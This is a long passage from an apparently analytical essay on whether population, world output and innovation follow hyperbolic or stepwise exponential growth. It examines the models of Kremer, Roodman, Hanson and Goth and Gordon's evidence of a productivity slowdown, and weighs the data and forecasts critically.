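The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income is above some level $\bar{y}$, population grows, and the extra mouths push income back down. When income is below that level, population shrinks. Income therefore always returns to $\bar{y}$, and technology alone determines how many people there are:

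$$P = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, a value Kremer uses, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology eventually multiplies the population by eight without making people richer.

The third assumption is about invention. Each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, however many other people there are. An idea also costs no more to invent if a billion people use it than if a hundred do. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, with $g$ standing for how inventive each person is:

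$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = gP$$

The dot means the change per year. From the Malthusian equation, population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, so

$$\frac{\dot{P}}{P} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}P$$

Population growth is therefore proportional to population. It follows that $1/P$ falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at some date $T$, which gives

$$P = \frac{(1-\alpha)/g}{T-t}$$

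This is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of exactly 1.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. Von Foerster's constant implies an increase of 0.56 points per billion. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82. The main fit had an R-squared of 0.92, which fell to 0.62 when Kremer gave longer periods more weight.

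Most of the support for strict proportionality comes from recent centuries. Kremer points out that population growth had already sped up before the Industrial Revolution, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.073% between then and 1600. But on his own figures, the average population was about thirteen times as large in the later period, so the growth rate should have risen about thirteenfold rather than only doubling.

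The theory can accommodate a weaker relationship. Kremer considers a more general equation for producing ideas, partly due to the economist Charles Jones:

$$\dot{A} = gP^{\psi}A^{\phi}$$

The exponent $\psi$ is above 1 if people are more inventive around others, and below 1 if they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how much existing technology helps with the next invention. Setting both to 1 gives the simple version. Jones argued that $\phi$ must be below 1, because productivity growth didn't speed up after the Second World War even though population rose.

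With the general equation, population growth is proportional to

$$P^{\psi-(1-\alpha)(1-\phi)}$$

If earlier inventions don't help people make new ones, $\phi$ is 0. With $\psi$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at two-thirds, the exponent is then two-thirds, so growth still accelerates and the curve still has a singularity date. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even as ideas become harder to find, in the sense that each one adds a smaller percentage to technology, as long as inventions keep increasing the number of inventors.

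### Regions cut off by the sea

A rising curve can't prove that larger populations produced more ideas, because technology might have sped up for some other reason and raised population as a side effect. To separate the two explanations, Kremer used a rough natural experiment from the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island near Tasmania. If each region began with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions had more potential inventors.

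Kremer compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus. He also calculated his simple model's prediction for each region, with the value of $g/(1-\alpha)$ chosen to give the right answer for the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
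| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

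The order is striking, but there are only five regions, and they differ in more than population. A large landmass, for example, has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area could have helped even if extra inventors did not.

The numbers fit less well than the order. The Americas had more than six times the population density that the model predicts. Matching the Old World would also require population growth to rise with population more than six times as steeply as it does in Kremer's long-run data. Kremer suggests several causes, including an underestimate of the initial population and very limited contact across the Sahara, which makes it doubtful that the Old World was a single region. The test supports the claim that more people produced more technology, but it provides little evidence about the exact form of the equation.

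### Where the loop broke

The feedback between population and ideas makes population grow faster than exponentially only if better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. In the twentieth century, it stopped doing so. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen by more than half.

Kremer's fuller model explains why this was likely to happen. There is a limit to how fast people can multiply, so as the number of inventors rises, technology eventually improves faster than population can keep up, and income per person starts to climb. At low incomes, extra money means that more children survive, but as incomes rise further, people tend to have fewer children, because education costs more and parents' time is worth more. Population growth therefore slows as technology advances. Demographers call the change from high birth and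 death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

Von Foerster and his colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, and calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one method. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Most countries lowered their birth rates without such taxes. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the decline to falling mortality, contraception and the move to cities.

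Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that no one could ever have expected the hyperbola to work as a real forecast. Biology limits how many children women can have, and the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling child mortality, which has little further to fall once it is low. Ediev adds that people in most of the world now say they want about two children, so they are limiting population growth themselves, as the peoplo-stat was meant to do. He still thinks the old curve may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge.

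In *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall argued that von Foerster's mathematics was sound and that the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. He warned against making the same mistake with falling birth rates. If the whole world shrank at Japan's present rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, the planet would be nearly empty by 3108. He applied the warning to forecasts about technology and AI too, since progress that is fast now won't necessarily accelerate forever.

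Yakovenko's new curve already looks doubtful for this reason. He replaced the infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, after which population declines. The UN estimates that the population reached 8.23 billion in 2025 and was still growing by about 70 million people a year. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but even on those figures growth would have to stop almost immediately to match the curve. The UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

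If $\phi$ is 1, a constant population keeps technology growing at a constant rate, but if $\phi$ is below 1, the population must grow steadily to maintain that rate. Kremer estimates $\phi$ at two-fifths and $\psi$ at six-fifths, assuming that technology improves by 2% a year while population grows by 1%. With those values and a constant population, the growth rate of technology would fall from 2% to 1% in about 83 years. Technology would still improve, but its growth would no longer accelerate unless a larger share of people did research or machines took over some of the work.

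### Revolutions per person

Kremer's theory also links growth to the timing of revolutions. If a technological revolution is an improvement in technology of a fixed percentage, then in the simple version of the model each revolution takes the same number of person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year).

On a hyperbola with the form $N = K/(T-t)$, the number of person-years between two dates is

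$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2} \frac{K}{T-t}\,dt = K\ln\frac{T-t_1}{T-t_2}$$

Equal numbers of person-years therefore each take up the same fraction of the time then remaining before $T$, which is the constant-ratio rule for shrinking gaps. If the theory is right, hyperbolic population growth explains the rule, and the rule should fail once population no longer follows the hyperbola.

Applying Kremer's population figures to the usual list of revolutions gives the following gaps, with UN figures for the last row.

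| Gap | Years | Billions of person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Farming to printing | about 10,450 | 560 |
| Printing to industry | 323 | 175 |
| Industry to electricity | 111 | 120 |
| Electricity to nuclear power and computers | 63 | 115 |
| Nuclear power and computers to biotechnology | 28 | 85 |
| Biotechnology to the internet | 18 | 85 |
| Internet to 2026, with no new entry | 35 | 240 |

The first gap is 580 times as long as the gap between biotechnology and the internet when measured in years, but less than seven times as long in person-years, because so few people were alive in the early period. The remaining difference could easily be due to entries missing from the list between farming and printing, such as writing and iron. These calculations have all the problems of the list, so they can't confirm the theory, but they show that revolutions could look much more frequent without people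 having become much more inventive.

By the same arithmetic, the gaps between revolutions would stop shrinking before they reached zero. If each revolution takes 85 billion person-years, one would now arrive about every ten years, and about every eight once population reaches the UN's projected peak, but no faster after that. The 240 billion person-years since 1991 should already have produced nearly three revolutions. Smartphones and generative AI might count as two. If they don't, each revolution now takes more person-years than before, as we would expect if ideas are getting harder to find.

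### Roodman's model of world output

Population growth has slowed, but output per person has kept rising, so the economy as a whole might keep accelerating. Roodman (2020) tested this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, using estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know what the distant past might imply about the future.

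Without its random element, his equation for the growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot{Y}}{Y} = sY^{B}$$

where $Y$ is output and $s$ and $B$ are constants. If $B$ is 0, growth is exponential. If $B$ is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model. Any positive value produces a singularity date. Roodman's estimate was about 0.55.

He then added random shocks, so that a plague or a run of good inventions could change the size of the economy and affect all later growth. He simulated 10,000 histories from the Stone Age onwards. In a smaller set of twenty, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and hadn't done so by 5000 CE in others. The median date was 1527. For simulations starting from the actual economy of 2019, the estimated median was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side.

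That range reflects uncertainty about the median, not the spread of dates among the simulated histories. It also ignores the possibility that the equation is wrong. To check the equation, Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data up to one date and predicted the next value. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, even though the fitted data by then included much of the Industrial Revolution. The four most recent values, all since 1990, were low compared with the forecasts.

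If the model were right, the fourteen results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur in about 1% of such series. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

Recent growth has been much slower than the model predicts. If shocks are ignored, an exponent of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 imply growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. It then grew by roughly 19% between 2019 and 2025. Restarting the same curve from 2025 moves the singularity to about 2050, so it became only about three years closer over those six years.

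A commenter on the post *Hyperbolic growth* goes further and suggests that the fastest growth may be behind us. World output grew by about 6% in 1965 and now grows by about 3.5% a year, although the economy has doubled three times since, and the commenter thinks such a fall is unprecedented. Growth was particularly high in 1965, but it still averaged about 5% over the 1960s. In response to this sort of evidence, Roodman says that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of invention and that nobody can yet tell whether this one is permanent.

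He also argues that explosive growth follows from ordinary economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three over a generation, output doubles. If it doubles technology too, output doubles again, to four. With four times as much to invest, the economy can add four units of each input in the next generation instead of one, so every input triples from two to six. Output is then $6\times6$, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Standard growth models do not show this acceleration because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy.

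The example depends on people investing in more people as well as in machines and ideas, and investment in more people weakened in the demographic transition. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, his simulated explosion turns into a collapse. He takes the singularity as a sign that a growing economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse.

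### What the ancient figures are worth

Garfinkel (2020) made the best-known case against this reading of history in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that figures for ancient output are largely guesses, and that the record fits a few separate eras of exponential growth about as well as it fits one long acceleration.

The first criticism is hard to dispute. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of bare subsistence per person. Most people lived close to that level before 1800, so his output series mostly reflects population. McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas supplies many of the population figures, admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

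Another widely used series, from DeLong (1998), has a deeper problem. It had estimates of world income per person only from 1820. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong noticed that income and population growth rose together between about 1850 and 1950, and used that relation to infer earlier incomes from population growth. Faster population growth therefore automatically means higher output in those inferred figures, so a finding that the two rose together partly reflects DeLong's assumption.

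Agreement between datasets is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Angus Maddison, the most cited authority on historical incomes, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for the period before 1500. DeLong took his population estimates from Kremer, who had taken most of them from the same atlas.

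Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors in the population figures should hide the link between size and growth, since an estimate that is too low for one date makes the following growth look too fast. He also observed that McEvedy and Jones thought population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off. If their guesses reflected that view, the bias would make a smooth acceleration less likely to appear in the data. This is a good reply about population, but it doesn't answer the objection to the output figures that DeLong calculated from population growth.

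Garfinkel mainly tested whether growth is proportional to size, meaning that $B$ is 1, and rejected that hypothesis. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that this was the wrong test, because a singularity needs only a $B$ above 0. Roodman is right about the mathematics, and a lower $B$ also fits the weak acceleration before 1600. But a positive $B$ doesn't settle the dispute, because fitting a single curve to a series of exponential eras, each faster than the last, will also produce a positive $B$. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* judges the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and says its author is far from confident.

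The two descriptions differ most about the periods between the great transitions, where the data are poorest. Roodman's first two data points are five thousand years apart. For the one transition with better records, his test is evidence against a single smooth curve. Yakovenko needs a new set of constants from about 1700, and Kremer finds a break at 1800 if he leaves out the slowdown after 1960. If growth jumped to a new rate with industrialization, the steady approach to a date near 2026 described only the three centuries after the jump, and the earlier eleven thousand years contributed almost nothing to it.

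## World history as a few jumps between growth rates

World output may instead have grown at a few fairly steady rates, with a quick change whenever a faster one took over. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, formally modelled this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), and as far as he knew he was the first to do so. He calls each period of steady growth a growth mode and found three since the first humans, which he labelled hunting, farming and industry. He revised the figures until 2000.

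### The data and the model

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output between two million BCE and 2000 CE, most of them from DeLong's series. He replaced DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE, which rested on forty-year-old speculation, with newer population estimates of about ten thousand people in two million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The data for more than 99% of the period therefore depend on those two estimates and the figure of about four million people for 10,000 BCE.

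Hanson's first model adds several exponentials together. A small term that grows quickly makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtakes the rest. Four terms fitted the data well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two correspond to hunting and farming and the last to modern industry, but Hanson found the 58-year term hard to interpret. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than the other three terms alone could produce.

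He therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode $x$ with a new mode $y$, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

$$C = (x^{a}+y^{a})^{1/a}$$

The growth rate of the whole economy is then an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by $x^a$ and $y^a$. If $a$ is 1, the formula is the sum $x + y$. If $a$ is very large, the economy switches abruptly when $y$ overtakes $x$. If $a$ is close to zero, the weights shift slowly even though $y$ grows much faster than $x$.

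In the best fit, $a$ was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson takes a high value to mean that the new way of life replaced the old one, and a low value that the two complemented each other. This is plausible, since farmers and hunters competed for land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. With these values, the weight on the new mode rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry.

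| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the larger part | Doublings of world output it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date for industry is as late as 2020 because the transition was slow. In this model, the economy of 2000 was still a mixture of the farming and industrial modes, so it doubled about every 15 years. Growth should then have kept speeding up until output doubled every 6.3 years.

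Hanson's CES model had an average error of 1.7%. The best single hyperbola, the continuous alternative, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model had some advantage in this comparison, because it has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the mathematics oddly implies that all the modes already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become noticeable. This can't be literally true. With a 15-year doubling time, the industrial economy of 4700 BCE would have been about $10^{132}$ times smaller than that of 1903, which is far less than one person's work. Hanson offers a more sensible reading, in which a mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density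 or level of technology. A new mode could still grow unnoticed at first. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

### What a third jump would bring

The change from hunting to farming shortened the economy's doubling time from 224,000 years to 909 years, a factor of about 246. The change to industry shortened it to 6.3 years, a factor of about 144. A third jump of either size would shorten it to between nine and sixteen days. At one doubling every sixteen days, the economy would grow about seven-million-fold in a year.

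Such a change could begin with almost no warning. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, gives an example in which the next transition is as gradual as the last one. The economy grows by 6% in 2040, and growth rises in 2041 by no more than a normal fluctuation. Growth is then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The years are only illustrative, but on this view the lack of any acceleration today is little evidence about growth in the 2040s.

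The narrow range of nine to sixteen days depends on the choice of model. In the sum of four exponentials, the 58-year term splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. Repeating one of that model's jumps gives a new doubling time of about three weeks to four years. The CES model fits only slightly better than the sum of exponentials, with 8.5% less squared error.

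Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from the data up to 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the arrival of the industrial mode in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time changed only from 6.4 years to 6.3. He concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates.

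Growth since 2000 casts doubt on the rates too. With Hanson's constants, the CES formula implies that output should have grown about 3.8-fold between 2000 and 2025 and should now be growing by nearly 6% a year. It actually grew about 2.4-fold and is growing by about 3.5% a year. DeLong's series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods that ordinary statistics miss, but adding this allowance at his rate would raise actual growth over the period to only about 2.8-fold.

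The world economy has therefore never doubled in 6.3 years and shows no sign of approaching that rate. If we use a doubling time of 20 years instead, the second jump was only about 45-fold, and a third jump of 45- to 246-fold would still bring a doubling time of one to five months. Hanson's restatement in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses a 15-year doubling time and jumps of 60- to 250-fold to get a new doubling time of a week to a month, but those numbers give three weeks to three months.

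### When it would come

Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would arrive by assuming that each mode produces a similar amount of growth. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings of world output and farming for 7.6. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, the next mode would have arrived in 1996, or in 1976 if it had lasted for as many as farming. Both dates had passed when he wrote the paper.

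He got a later date, 2072, by comparing industry with an earlier era in which the brains of the largest-brained animals doubled in size about sixteen times. He also got later dates by counting only the doublings after a mode becomes the larger part of the economy. Industry had yet to reach that point, so the count starts in 2020, and the next mode arrives in 2067 or 2075, or in 2120 if industry is compared with the era of brain growth. These three dates assume that industry doubles every 6.3 years from 2020.

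Hanson's 2004 essay estimated that the next jump would come "within about the next seven industry mode doublings", which he took to mean about seventy years. The economy has since doubled more slowly than he assumed. In his later blog post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he reports that it has doubled every 24 years on average since 1980, and every 20 years since 1961. At 20 years each, seven doublings from 2004 would take until 2144.

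In the post, Hanson also now expects growth to end. He forecasts that world population will peak in about thirty years and then shrink, and that output and innovation will shrink with it. To estimate how much innovation remains after the peak, he adds up everything that the shrinking economy would ever produce, then calculates how long an economy growing at today's rate would take to produce as much. If output halves every 60 years, the answer is 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at today's growth rate, or about three doublings. The industrial era would then end after roughly thirteen or fourteen doublings, more than the hunting or farming eras but fewer than the era of brain growth.

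Cheap machines with human-level intelligence could replace the workers lost as the population shrinks and keep the economy growing, but Hanson thought it would be hard to build them in time. *This Too Shall Pass* predicts a large economic decline within the next few centuries. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, by contrast, puts the next jump in the growth rate within roughly a century, if past patterns hold. His forecast of a jump therefore now depends heavily on AI arriving before the population falls too far.

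### Most revolutions disappear

Hanson's model includes only two of the eight revolutions on the usual list, farming and industry. His 2004 essay lists writing, printing presses, steam engines, electricity and radio among the innovations the model leaves out. He argues that most big changes are part of an existing growth mode and don't raise its growth rate. The same is true of computers and the internet, since growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and no particular technology had a clear effect on it.

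If this is right, the gaps of 111, 63, 28 and 18 years between recent revolutions are irrelevant to when the next jump will come. A new invention could be as important as electricity and still leave the world economy doubling every 20 years.

The omitted revolutions may still have been important. Growth at a constant rate needs a steady supply of improvements, and without electricity or computers it might have slowed. The growth rate also doesn't measure how much a technology changes people's lives. Electric light and refrigeration transformed ordinary homes in rich countries, which is enough to count as a technological revolution in the usual sense.

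Hanson's model can still explain why important events seem to cluster near the present. If each mode lasts a similar number of doublings, and the doublings become a hundred or more times faster, each mode must be far shorter than the last. Roodman observes that an infinite series of such modes would lead to a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential. With eight doublings per mode and a 144-fold jump each time, all the modes after industry would fit into about four months. Hanson doesn't expect an infinite series, because he thinks one or a few more modes would bring the economy to physical limits, probably within a few decades.

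### Two jumps are too few

Hanson calls the sizes of the jumps remarkably consistent, but three modes have only two jumps between them, too few to show whether jumps are getting larger or smaller, or how much they normally vary. If jump sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting a third value from two gives a 95% range for the next jump from a factor of about 0.5 to about 68,000. That corresponds to a doubling time between 12 years and 50 minutes.

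Hanson adds earlier eras to get more jumps. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so growth in the hunting era was about 150 times as fast. Distances between galaxies will eventually double about every ten billion years, so brains grew about 300 times as fast as that. But these quantities have little in common with economic output, and Hanson concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with it. The size of each jump also depends on what one measures. The volume of space doubles three times as fast as the distance across it, so using volume would reduce the second jump from about 300 times to about 100.

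The hunting era provides weak evidence even for the first of the two main jumps. Its doubling time of 224,000 years is an average over two million years, and radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado suggest that forager populations sometimes grew far faster. The long-run average may still be right, but these faster periods suggest that part of the 246-fold jump comes from comparing a very long average with a much shorter one.

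In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looks to archaeology to test his prediction that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had objects typical of much later sites. These findings count against a sudden revolution, but they don't favour his model over a single smooth acceleration. They also fit poorly with his own paper, in which farming contributes almost nothing to the growth rate before 8000 BCE and then takes over quite sharply. He admits the data for these periods are poor.

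Hanson's wording became more cautious as he revised the paper. The May 2000 version says that if future transitions resemble past ones, it is hard to escape the conclusion that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. By December, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one might appear. Cold Takes finds no very strong reason to expect future transitions to resemble past ones, but accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

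### Goth's shorter calculation

In *The next technological revolution could come this century*, Aidan Goth makes a similar forecast without data on output. He uses only the approximate dates of the origin of *Homo sapiens* (300,000 years ago), the start of farming (10,000 years ago) and the Industrial Revolution (200 years ago). He assumes that the waits between revolutions shrink by a constant factor, and that the time each revolution takes shrinks in the same way.

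Farming arrived about 2,900 centuries after the first *Homo sapiens*. The Industrial Revolution came about 88 centuries after farming was established where it began, so the second wait was about 33 times shorter. If the next wait is shorter by the same factor, it will last 2.7 centuries and end about seventy years from now. The revolutions themselves also became faster. The change to farming took about 2,000 years in any one place, while the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years in Britain, which is 25 times faster. If the next revolution is faster by the same factor, it will take about three years. If the change to farming took only 200 years, the same calculation gives about thirty years.

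Goth asks how sceptical people should be, before looking at other evidence, that this century will bring a revolution. He concludes that history doesn't make one overwhelmingly unlikely. He also says that he used very little data, that other evidence deserves much more weight, and that his estimates probably aren't useful for forecasting. Two revolutions, he writes, are too few to judge even by eye whether the waits shrink by a constant factor.

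The result depends heavily on the starting point. The origin of *Homo sapiens* isn't a technological revolution, and Hanson's series instead begins about two million years ago. With that date, Goth's method puts the next revolution only about 40 years after the Industrial Revolution, in the middle of the nineteenth century. Measuring the second wait from the beginning of farming has a smaller effect, moving his forecast from 70 to about 130 years ahead.

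Goth justifies the constant factor with the same person-years argument that follows from Kremer's model. He notes that population recently stopped growing hyperbolically, so the argument no longer supports ever shorter waits.

### Borrowed support for AI and nanotechnology

Bostrom (2014) opens the first chapter of *Superintelligence* with Hanson's three doubling times and the prospect of a world economy that doubles every two weeks. He illustrates the earlier jumps by how long humanity took to add enough productive capacity to support another million people at subsistence level. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BCE, and it takes ninety minutes today.

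Bostrom says he places little weight on the pattern. He suggests that someone who believes in another jump may find it hard to imagine output doubling within weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than ours. But he says the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously doesn't depend on curve-fitting or extrapolating from past growth, so refuting Hanson's model wouldn't undermine the book's main argument.

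Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, used the same history to support a different technology, molecular manufacturing. Treder was a founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which expected this technology to drive a new industrial revolution within decades. He quoted Hanson's 2004 essay at length and wrote that its emphasis on robotics, AI and machines that replace workers "fits nicely" with the center's view.

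The fit depends on how broadly molecular manufacturing is defined. Treder described it as a blend of machines, robotics and supercomputer intelligence, which already includes the technology Hanson thought would matter. Hanson reasoned that wages account for about 70% of world income, so only something that replaced human labour could speed up the whole economy so much. He mentioned speculation about faster growth from mature nanotechnology in his paper, but later wrote that even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital much cheaper. A factory that placed every atom correctly but still needed people to design, sell and manage its products would not meet his condition.

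## Whether innovation has sped up or slowed since 1900

World economic growth reflects both new inventions and the spread of old ones to poorer countries, so it can't alone show whether invention is still accelerating. Economists who want to separate the two usually study the United States, which has been among the most technologically advanced countries since about 1900 and so has had less to gain from copying others.

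### A peak in the middle of the century

The simplest measure of innovation is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. It rises when people invent better methods, but also when employers buy more machines or hire better-educated workers. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, points out that it includes better organisation as well as better technology, so it measures innovation only roughly.

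The economist Robert Gordon has made the best-known case that growth peaked long ago. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018), he calculated that American output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75% from 1970 to 2006, and 0.97% from 2006 to 2016. He compared years with similar unemployment, so booms and recessions don't explain the decline. He found that slower improvement in schooling accounts for only a small part of it. Growth has also slowed in Western Europe and the richer countries of East Asia.

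The first four rows of the next table show Gordon's TFP figures, from MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016). The last two rows are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) and cover only private nonfarm businesses, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first four.

| Period | TFP growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
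|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 70 years |

If innovation were still accelerating, doubling times should be shrinking. They did shrink in the early twentieth century. Total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as between 1890 and 1920, according to *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon 2016). No period in the table since 1970 has come close to the 1920–1970 rate.

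In 1961, the economist Solomon Fabricant correctly observed that American productivity had grown substantially faster since the First World War than in the quarter-century before it. That faster growth ended less than ten years later.

### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon's explanation is that some inventions matter more than others, and that an unusual number of the most important ones came close together. In three months at the end of 1879, Edison tested a practical light bulb, Karl Benz got an internal-combustion engine to work, and David Edward Hughes sent a wireless signal a few hundred metres. Gordon calls the period from 1870 to 1970 the "special century", during which life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from 45 to 72.

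Many of these changes can't be repeated. Cars went from nonexistent to nearly universal, and later changes could only improve them. Passenger jets are no faster than they were in the 1950s. Infant mortality in the United States fell from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% in the late twentieth century, so even eliminating it would now save fewer than one baby in a hundred.

Gordon argues that inventions since 1970 have mostly affected entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much less. Computers and the web raised productivity when offices replaced paper files and typewriters, but that was a one-time gain, and he thinks most businesses had made it by 2005. Scientific American goes further and denies that computers, the internet and biotechnology amount to a third industrial revolution.

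The timing of the peak complicates Gordon's case. He finds that TFP grew fastest in the 1940s, some seventy years after the light bulb, and he partly credits the Depression and the war, which pushed firms to reorganise and led the government to build dams and factories. TFP growth can therefore be slow after an important invention, and fast partly because of events that have little to do with invention. If digital technology took as long as electricity to have its full effect, the peak from the personal computer might still be ahead. Gordon argues that the digital peak has already passed, between 1994 and 2004.

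The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar argument in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) by comparing his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could name the spread of computing and the contraceptive pill. He had also watched men walk on the moon, but "with little to come of it".

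One of Nordmann's readers said he had shared this impression at first, but when he tried to list the changes since about 1957, he kept thinking of more, including mobile phones, satellite navigation, MRI scanners and container shipping. Another objected that a timeline of inventions proves nothing because it depends on which ones the author picks. This objection is fair, and it also applies to lists of revolutions. Nordmann also underrated recent medicine when he wrote that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated". Adjusted for age, the American death rate from stroke fell by about three-quarters between 1950 and 2008. His comparison of child mortality is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of inventions, though it measures only one kind of progress.

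### The newest figures

Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, which so far looks too pessimistic. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), labour productivity in American business outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth was 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Gordon's forecast covers the whole economy, where productivity usually grows more slowly than in business, but the difference is probably too small to make his forecast accurate.

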